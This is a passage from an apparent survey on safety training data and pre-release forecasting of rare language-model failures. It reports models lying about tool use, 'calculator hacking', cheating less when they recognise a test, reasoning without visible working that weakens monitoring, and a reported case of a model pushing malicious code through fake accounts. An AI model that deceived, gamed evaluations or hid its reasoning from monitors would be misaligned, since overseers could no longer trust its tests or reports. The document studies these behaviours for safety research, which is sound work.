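The number of safety examples equals their share times the total, so no experiment can change one of the three and hold both of the others fixed. Three mixtures are enough to separate share from quantity:

| Mixture | Total examples | Red-team share | Red-team examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 |
| B | 250,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| C | 250,000 | 5% | 12,500 |

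Mixtures A and B have the same number of red-team examples in different proportions, while A and C have the same proportion but different numbers. The developer would train two versions of each mixture. In one, all the harmless examples would come from ordinary use. In the other, a borderline example would replace an ordinary one for every red-team example. The same model would write all the answers, since López-Ávila and colleagues found that the source of the answers matters. Three runs of each version would make 18 models, plus a few trained with no safety data for comparison.

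The model should be large, and the developer should test it after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. The tests would need borderline prompts, new kinds of attack and a random sample of real traffic, and people would need to grade the quality of the answers as well as count refusals. The traffic sample would also show how common borderline prompts are. It would have to be big, because at Meta's false refusal rate of 0.05%, 20,000 ordinary messages would lead to only about ten.

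If B refused more real users than A in both versions, oversampling would cause extra refusals that borderline data can't prevent, and supporters of matching would have a strong case. If the difference appeared only in the version without borderline data, a developer could oversample dangerous requests as long as it oversampled their harmless counterparts too.

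## Forecasting failure rates from ordinary traffic

To decide which cases to oversample, a developer has to know where a new model will fail, but before release there is no record of the model in real use. People who favour matching deployment expect a large random sample of ordinary conversations to reveal the failures. Others, who favour oversampling, expect such a sample to miss the worst ones, so they test with prompts written or picked to be difficult.

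In June 2026 OpenAI published a direct test of the first idea, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reran old ChatGPT conversations with newer models, forecast how often each model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with the rates in real use.

### Deployment simulation

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
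2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated auditor to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add anything new to the list, fix the grading instructions for every item, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were failures such as producing sexual content or reinforcing a user's delusions, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing facts. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data, so the forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

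The new model also continues a conversation that the old model helped write, so the simulation can't show how the user might have responded if the new model had written the earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### Predicting increases and decreases

For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a problem will get better or worse. The researchers compared their simulation forecasts with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are tests for nine kinds of disallowed content, built from real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three releases, 13 of the real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so for 7 (54%).

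Failure rates on the hard tests and in real use sometimes moved in opposite directions. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the hard tests, while the rate in real use fell by almost half. GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm results later showed a similar mismatch.

The gap between 92% and 54% is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the hard tests' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the tests could not rank them. Without extremism, simulation got nine out of ten right and the hard tests got seven, a difference that could easily be chance. On all 27 comparisons, including those where the real rate barely moved, simulation got 20 right and the hard tests got 16.

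Still, the extremism result is a problem for anyone choosing training data from hard tests alone. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, but the test scores were perfect and gave no reason to add training data about extremism.

### Predicting the rates themselves

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

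| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation's forecast was within 5% of the actual rate. But the simulation had forecast a slight fall in the rate for emotional reliance, one of the areas where OpenAI had worked with clinicians, and that rate rose two and a half times.

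Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But almost any sensible guess would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

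Williams and colleagues had preregistered the old rate as the baseline forecast. By their scoring rule, the simulation beat it in 11 of the 20 categories but did no better on average (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer can't use this pattern directly, because they don't know in advance which categories will change. Trusting the simulation only when it predicts a large change doesn't help much either. Where the GPT-5.4 forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of about 1.5 or more, it was closer to the truth only about half the time.

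The simulation's lead over the hard tests also shrank, from eight of the nine categories to six, after the researchers corrected a mistake in how they had converted hard-test scores into rates. The correction raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. The researchers had registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the results. They found the mistake after seeing the results. They disclose all of this and don't present the lead as a confirmed prediction.

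The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. It happened about 21 times as often as the simulation predicted.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were unchanged, any large difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated setting. The setting accounted for most of the error in the worst categories, and with a perfect one the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect they ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. If so, the system around the model was harder to copy than what users say.

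Misbehaviour rates also drifted from week to week even when the model stayed the same. In the median category, this drift was larger than the change between models, although OpenAI was adjusting ChatGPT's instructions during the same period. Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

### From failure rates to training data

Each rate in the table combines how often a situation comes up with how often the model gets it wrong, so even an accurate forecast isn't enough to tell a developer which cases need more examples. In 100,000 messages, a kind of request that comes up 1,000 times and goes wrong 1% of the time produces ten failures, and so does one that comes up ten times and goes wrong every time. The model has plainly not learned what to do only in the second case. To tell the two apart, the developer also has to count how often each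 situation comes up, which is difficult for rare ones.

Developers also have to assess severity separately from frequency. GPT-5.4 invented facts 87 times as often as it gave unsafe help with self-harm, so a developer who ranked problems by frequency would put self-harm near the bottom.

Ordinary traffic seems better suited to finding problems that nobody listed. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulated deployment of that model, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, so it is weak evidence of how well the audit would find others. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers take this to rule out any new kind more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming that the auditor notices anything that occurs at least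 ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model generate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff's work with Codex, the company's coding agent.

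A judge model then compared each simulated session with the real one. At first it mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. The researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, and the judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance. A stronger judge might still detect a difference, but the result suggests that developers can forecast agents' behaviour this way as well.

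Old sessions are a weaker guide when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not captured, and the company paused access. Staff who had only used shorter-running models would have left few records of long tasks to replay. Williams and colleagues likewise warn that their results, all from one series of models, do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capability.

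### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so the team also tried WildChat, the public collection of conversations that Meta's researchers used to study feedback. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for sharing their chats. The team had three newer models each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

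The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, they correctly predicted which would misbehave more. That is better than guessing, but not accurate enough for a regulator to rely on heavily. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

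*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents public data as a way for governments and independent researchers to test models under realistic conditions. The evidence so far covers only OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, so it may work less well for another company's users.

### Tests that a model can recognise

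Ordinary conversations are also less likely than staged ones to trigger *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, stated or measurable, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test scores will overstate how well it behaves in deployment.

Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They then searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

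| Source of the conversation | Detector calls it a test | Model says it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests across all the traditional tests, including some in mathematics and question answering. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms in real traffic came from students with homework and people trying out what the model could do.

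The first column measures what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, and the second shows how often it raised the matter unprompted, which was far less often. Even the 26.8% comes almost entirely from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 44%; in many of the other scheming tests it was zero.

Newer models more often consider whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release and reports its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. The 96% is not comparable with the 26.8% for GPT-5.2 because the tests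 were different, and a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

There is less evidence on this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model found signs inside the network that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse.

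In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a honeypot that tempted models to cheat, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a coding task that nobody had designed as a honeypot. peralice calls the results very tentative, and chose this change to the prompt because it seemed the most telling. The added line also told the model about the test, and a model that only suspects a test may behave differently.

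Researchers have found that models can recognise tests, that some often consider whether they are being tested, and that a hint about testing reduced cheating in one honeypot. The broader claim that good test scores generally come from this recognition is an inference. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the evaluation.

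Even with realistic conversations, measuring deception requires seeing the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues count a false statement as an invented fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) warn that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. For example, according to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. If models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a forecast of deception could be too low even when every conversation is real.

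### What staged extremes might teach

The signs that distinguish a test from real use could also distinguish a staged training example. Suppose a developer adds 10,000 staged emergencies to the training mixture and rewards good behaviour in all of them. The model could learn to behave well in all emergencies or only in those that look staged, since both rules fit the data equally well. If it learned the second rule, it would still pass every test built in the same style.

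The detector separates test transcripts from real ones well enough to leave a lot of room for the second rule. It flagged at least 98.9% of test transcripts and 5.4% of real ones, so the total variation distance between the two kinds is at least 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. At that distance, Alloula and colleagues' bound on the effect of a group's share no longer rules anything out.

This argument is hypothetical, because Williams and colleagues did not train any model on staged emergencies. Their detector also compared tests with all real traffic, most of which is nothing like an emergency, so part of the difference it found comes from subject matter. A better comparison would use real and staged crises with the same subject and length. If the detector still told them apart, a developer would have reason to worry about the staged ones. Anthropic's experience with honeypot training is consistent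 with this worry, since the model it trained that way did well on the tests and badly in unfamiliar situations. But a model that had learned too narrow a lesson would produce the same result without any awareness of tests.

Real emergencies can also look staged. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that real people were part of a simulation. A model that has seen extreme situations mostly in artificial training data might have some reason to make that mistake. Oversampling staged cases would strengthen that reason, because more of the extreme situations in its training data would be staged.

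A developer could reduce both risks by building rare-case examples from real conversations, as OpenAI did for its hard tests, or by placing staged examples in realistic surroundings. In the simulated deployments, the detector flagged only 5.1% of conversations as tests, a slightly lower share than in real traffic. But if a danger has never occurred, there are no real conversations from which to build examples of it.

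### Failures beyond the sample

OpenAI recommends traditional tests for risks that are severe but very rare, and simulation for those above a certain frequency. Some of the rates in the GPT-5.4 study are already near that frequency. The previous rate for extremism, 0.8 per 100,000, came from a sample of about 200,000 conversations, so it probably represents one or two cases. A developer can't reliably tell from so few cases whether more training data has helped.

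Williams and colleagues write that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, that failure would happen about 120 times a week. They suggest skewing the sample towards likely failures and correcting for this afterwards, though this would still miss failures that arise only from abilities that were never used in the old conversations.

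## Estimating failures too rare to observe

To calculate what share of the training data a dangerous case should get, a developer needs to know roughly how often the case comes up. Checking whether the training worked also requires knowing how often the model fails on it. Ordinary testing gives almost no information about either rate when the failure happens once in 10 million conversations.

### What plain sampling costs

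The obvious way to estimate a failure probability p is to run N random trials and divide the number of failures by N. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, show that for a rare failure the typical relative error δ is about 1/√(N · p). The number of trials needed is therefore

N = 1 / (p · δ²)

If the probability of failure is one in 10 million, a developer needs a billion trials to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. Those trials would include about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10.

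A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of N clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^N, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. After a million clean trials, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below three in a million, which is 30 times the true rate in this example. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. Three failures per million messages would then mean over 7,500 failures a day.

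Plain sampling's one great advantage, as Beck and Zuev point out, is that its accuracy doesn't depend on how complicated the system is or on the shape of the set of failures. The faster methods all lose some of this independence.

### Moving the samples towards failure

Importance sampling can also make failures common in a test. The tester draws trials from a distribution q that favours failures, then weights each result by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. The ideal q is p restricted to failures, but constructing it requires already knowing the failure probability.

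The *cross-entropy method* looks for the closest match to the ideal q within a family of simple distributions. Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*. The tester chooses the settings v that maximise

average of ln q_v(x) over the failures

At first there are no failures to average over, so the tester works up to them through a series of easier targets.

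Suppose a bridge fails when a gust is more than 5.2 standard deviations above the average, which happens about once in 10 million gusts. An engineer simulates gusts from the real bell curve, takes the strongest tenth and moves the centre of the curve to their average, about 1.8 standard deviations above the original centre. The engineer repeats this, using weights to correct for each move, and the centre shifts to about 3.3, then 4.8 and finally 5.4, where more than half of the simulated gusts break the bridge. About 600 gusts from this last curve are enough to estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling would need a billion gusts for the same accuracy.

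Now suppose the engineer overlooked that an easterly gust of only 4.5 standard deviations also breaks the bridge. The true failure probability is about 3.5 in a million, 35 times the engineer's estimate. Fewer than one in 10²² gusts from the shifted curve would be easterly and that strong, so nothing in the 600 results would look wrong. In theory the estimate is still right on average, because of the enormous weight given to easterly gusts that the engineer will never see.

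Uribe and colleagues note that the weights often become very uneven when a problem has many uncertain inputs, and that earlier versions of the method stopped working well at around a hundred inputs. They handle more inputs by finding the few combinations that matter for failure and shifting only those.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

*Splitting* reaches the failure through a chain of less rare events, without changing the distribution. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes a simple version. The tester picks a measure of progress towards failure, sets a series of levels, and saves the state of every simulation that reaches the next level. The next batch of simulations starts from those saved states. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of simulations that reached the next level in each batch.

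Here is an invented example in which a simulated car follows another one, with 1,000 drives at each stage.

| Starting point | Next level | Drives that reach it | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | Gap under 10 metres | 50 | 0.05 |
| Gap under 10 metres | Gap under 5 metres | 40 | 0.04 |
| Gap under 5 metres | Gap under 1 metre | 20 | 0.02 |
| Gap under 1 metre | Collision | 25 | 0.025 |

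The product is one in a million. If the drives at each stage are independent, the relative error is about 36%. The staged estimate took 4,000 drives, while plain sampling would need about 7.6 million to reach the same relative error.

*Subset simulation* applies the same idea when all the randomness is in a list of inputs drawn at the start, such as the strengths of a bridge's parts. The tester makes small random changes to the inputs that came closest to failure, instead of restarting a simulation halfway, and keeps each changed version only if it still reaches the current level.

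Both methods depend on the measure of progress. A car hit from the side may never have come close to the car in front, so the levels in the table would miss that collision.

### Rare-event tests for self-driving cars

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues used importance sampling to test a real automated vehicle. They trained simulated drivers to create dangerous encounters, using reinforcement learning on data from natural driving. They cut the uneventful moments out of each recorded sequence and joined the critical ones together, so that uneventful moments would not dominate the training.

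The vehicle drove on physical highway and urban test tracks while an augmented-reality system added simulated traffic around it. Feng and colleagues then reweighted the results to recover the rates in natural driving. Their tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

The reweighting depends on a model of how often real drivers do each thing. Suppose real drivers cut in once in every 10,000 times they face a given situation, and the trained driver cuts in half the time. A crash caused by one such cut-in then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or one five-thousandth of a crash. If the driving records understate how often people cut in, the estimated rate of these crashes will be too low by the same factor.

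### Conversation has no traffic model

A driver's situation can be described by the positions and speeds of a few nearby vehicles, and the next move is one of a small number of manoeuvres. Researchers can record millions of similar moments and count what people did. Chatbot users, however, almost never send the same long message twice. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of just ten tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A developer can draw messages from the logs, as OpenAI did when it simulated deployment, but can't look up p(x), the probability of a newly invented message, which is needed to calculate its importance weight.

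A language model could assign a probability to any message, but that would be the probability of the model generating it, not of a user sending it.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided this problem by testing on eight artificial distributions that they could write down exactly, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words drawn independently of one another. They estimated how often very small language models, with one to four layers, would choose a particular next token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these with more than four billion samples per distribution, but allowed each estimation method to run the model only 65,536 times.

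Two importance-sampling methods came closest to the true values. Both used the model's gradients to find input tokens that made the target more likely. One treated each position separately and did better on the smallest model. The other changed one token at a time, taking the whole input into account, and did better on the larger models, probably because tokens interact more in them. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that independent tokens and one-token outputs are unrealistic, since the behaviours people worry about involve long responses or actions.

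In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They draw a random point from a bell curve in many dimensions and convert it into a prompt by picking the nearest tokens in another model's vocabulary. Subset simulation then moves towards points whose prompts cause worse behaviour. They used as few as 200 evaluations to measure how often a prompt caused an extremely long response from the two commercial models.

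But users don't choose their words this way. Eshra and colleagues warn that their results are "not estimates of deployment prevalence", and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different model to define the prompts. The method can show which of two models is more prone to runaway responses on the same strange prompts, but not how often a developer should expect those responses in deployment.

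### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a sample, so they don't need p(x). A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one if the user asks again. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability* and study how the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts grows as the set gets larger.

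Jones and colleagues found that the growth is fairly regular. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten. For example, if Q is one in a billion for the worst prompt in 100 and one in a million for the worst in 1,000, the number of zeros has fallen by a third, from nine to six. The forecast is then four zeros, or one in 10,000, for 10,000 prompts and about one in 460 for 100,000 prompts. They fit this trend to the ten worst prompts in the test set.

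The method was tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using model-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. In the wider set of tests for the single worst prompt, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

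These forecasts are useful for events that nobody has yet seen, but they assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. In these experiments, one model generated both sets by following one kind of instruction. Real attackers might find a new type of prompt that works far better than the trend predicts, and the ten worst prompts in an old test set would not reveal it.

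### Rare responses to a single prompt

It is easier to determine how likely a model's response is than how likely a user's message is. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so a developer can calculate exactly how likely any response to a given prompt is. Three methods from 2026 use these probabilities to estimate how often a model will respond to a fixed prompt in some rare way.

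*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses *transition path sampling*, a method borrowed from physics. The method cuts a complete response at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours extreme responses. The researchers ran this with ten strengths of bias in each direction and combined the runs to recover the original probabilities.

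One study used an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories and looked for stories that were very hard to read. Its method generated roughly as many tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, but could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Many of the extreme stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model still assigned them fairly high probabilities.

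The process can get stuck because it changes one response a little at a time. Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates for the rarest events by nearly 100%, although the researchers think the order of magnitude is right. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as responses get closer to the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known probabilities, it found no examples of any event rarer than about one in 100,000.

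Yang and colleagues' method, *Iterative Unalignment*, trains a copy of the model to misbehave more often and samples responses from the copy. It then weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The weight for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. If the original is 1.2 times as likely as the copy to choose each of 50 tokens, the weight is about 9,100. To prevent this, the training penalises the copy for departing from the original at each token, and the penalty increases when the weights become too uneven.

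They tested GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2 on more than 300 events, most of which were the appearance of a particular word. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small continuing "Once upon a time" for ten tokens. The gain is how many times more compute plain sampling needed than the method to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value.

| Event | Probability | Gain in samples | Gain including training |
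|---|---|---|---|
| One very rare word appears | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | about 250,000 | about 1,750 |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in that order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,090 | 35 |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 196 | 11 |
| "the", "was" and "and", in any order | 1 in 150 | 1.8 | 0.007 |

The gains are very large for the rarest words but much smaller when the event can happen in several ways. For common events, training the copy is a waste of effort. A harmful response by an agent is probably closer to the third row than the first, because it could take many forms.

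*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an earlier method that builds the misbehaving version by adjusting the model's internal activations instead of its weights. Yang and colleagues report a 10- to 20-fold gain for harmful responses with a probability of around one in 10,000. The method needs examples of the harmful behaviour to start with, which a developer may not have.

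*Weighted Ensemble* sampling, the method of Liu and colleagues, is a form of splitting. It samples every token from the original model, so it doesn't need a misbehaving copy. The model writes many responses in parallel, pausing at regular intervals. At each pause, the method sorts the unfinished responses into groups, makes more copies of those in promising groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is right on average however the groups are chosen.

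The gains so far are small. For a toxic response that a 33-million-parameter story model produces about once in 80,000 tries, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity of the story so far did worse than plain sampling, and random grouping did much worse. Liu and colleagues also tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on harmful requests, but the examples they give for Llama 3.1 had failure rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain sampling can measure fairly easily.

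Progress toward a failure is again hard to measure. A car gets visibly closer to a collision, but the first words of a story may reveal little about how it will end. Liu and colleagues got their best results by grouping early fragments according to the model's internal activations, which developers can see but outside testers usually can't. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does the splitting inside the activations themselves, so its estimates are only as good as the distribution it fits to them.

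### Routes to failure that the search misses

All of these methods can miss a failure nobody foresaw, like the easterly gust. Yang and colleagues guide the training of their copy with a *surrogate*, a signal that should rise as the failure gets closer. If the failure is an agent deleting important data, the surrogate might be the probability of a delete command. But an agent could also destroy the data by overwriting it, which takes no delete command, so the copy might never learn to do that. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can't reveal this gap. The weights look well behaved because the missing responses, which would have had huge weights, never appear in the sample.

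Such an estimate will usually be too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. A developer could mix in plain samples from the original model as a safeguard. But if 100,000 plain samples contain no failure by an unknown route, the route's probability could still be as high as about three in 100,000. A guarantee against routes that nobody has thought of therefore takes as many samples as it would with plain sampling alone.

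Changing the definition of failure can also make estimates inaccurate. Liu and colleagues tuned several methods to find very toxic stories, then counted moderately toxic ones in the same samples. The two methods that had steered their sampling towards very toxic stories gave estimates about 60% too low. The best Weighted Ensemble estimates were off by only 1% or 2%, because that method always sampled from the original model. This matters for chatbots because developers often revise what they count as harmful.

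Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate a failure's probability without finding an example of it. They recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into about four billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. However, it could still work when searching for an example can't. For example, we can estimate the probability that a cryptographic hash function gives a chosen output by treating its output as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

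### How well a developer needs to know the frequency

At best, most of these methods estimate the frequency of such a rare event to within about a factor of ten, which is not precise enough to set a training share. Suppose a request makes up one in 10 million messages, and a failure on it does a million times the harm of an ordinary failure. With an exponent of 1/2 and equal difficulty, the learning-curve formula gives a best share of about 18%. If the true frequency is one in a million, the best share rises to 50%, and if it is one in 100 million, the best share falls to 4%.

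The methods that fix the prompt estimate how often the model fails once somebody has sent that prompt. The formula depends on how often people send prompts like it, which these methods don't estimate. Dorman and colleagues suggest combining precise estimates for a few prompts with Jones and colleagues' extrapolation to many, but the prompts would still have to come from real use.

A company with enough traffic could try to count the requests directly. If it receives 2.5 billion messages a day, a request that makes up one in 10 million messages arrives about 250 times a day. But a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of other messages would also produce 25 million false alarms. The company would need a far more precise classifier, or several in sequence, and would have to know how many real cases the classifiers missed.

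Developers have to rely mostly on judgement to decide what share of the training data should cover the most extreme failures. Rare-event estimates are more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts, because an error in how often the prompts occur affects both versions equally.

### Training on the failures

A search for rare failures gives the developer examples that it makes sense to use in training. Wu and Hilton point out that training to lower an importance-sampling estimate of a model's failure rate amounts to adversarial training. Redwood Research's experience with violent stories suggests that adversarial training helps but leaves some failures. The developer also has to supply a good response for each failure, because the search provides only bad ones.

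Training on the failures that a search finds makes the search's later estimates less accurate. Suppose a model fails once in a million tries, with 90% of failures coming by a route that the search covers and 10% by one that it misses. The search's estimate is 10% too low, which hardly matters. Training then cuts failures by the known route to a hundredth of their former rate but doesn't affect the other route. The true failure rate is now about 1.1 in 10 million, but the same search would give an estimate of 0.09 in 10 million, which is 12 times too low. The failure rate fell by a factor of about nine, but the developer would believe that it had fallen by a factor of 100.

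For the test, it would be better to hold back whole types of failure, or failures that a separate team found with a different method. A random tenth of the failures isn't enough, because they were found in the same ways as the rest. The developer should also rebuild the search for the new model, because a misbehaving copy of the old model shows where the old model was likely to fail, and the new one may fail in other ways.

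Wu and Hilton hope that developers could train a model to lower an estimate of its failure rate computed from its activations, which might reduce failures that no search has found. But the estimate assumes that two parts of the activations are independent, and training could lower it by making that assumption false without reducing the failures. To check whether failures had become rarer, the developer would need a different estimate that was not used in training.

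## What developers disclose about their mixtures

Developers of open models publish far more about their post-training data than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. The most detailed accounts give the size of each dataset, the source of its prompts and the rule for deciding how much of it to use. None of the open mixtures below comes from a calculation of expected harm or simply copies deployment frequencies.

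### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 explains how the company balanced its safety data but not how much it used. Meta added adversarial and borderline prompts to its helpful data and tracked the violation rate (the share of responses that break the safety rules) and the false refusal rate as the mixture changed. It used a higher ratio of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas to keep false refusals down.

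Meta's 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to become about as safe, and it still had a worse trade-off between the two errors. Meta's breakdown of its supervised fine-tuning data lists general English (53%), reasoning and tools (21%), code (15%) and three smaller categories, but has no entry for safety.

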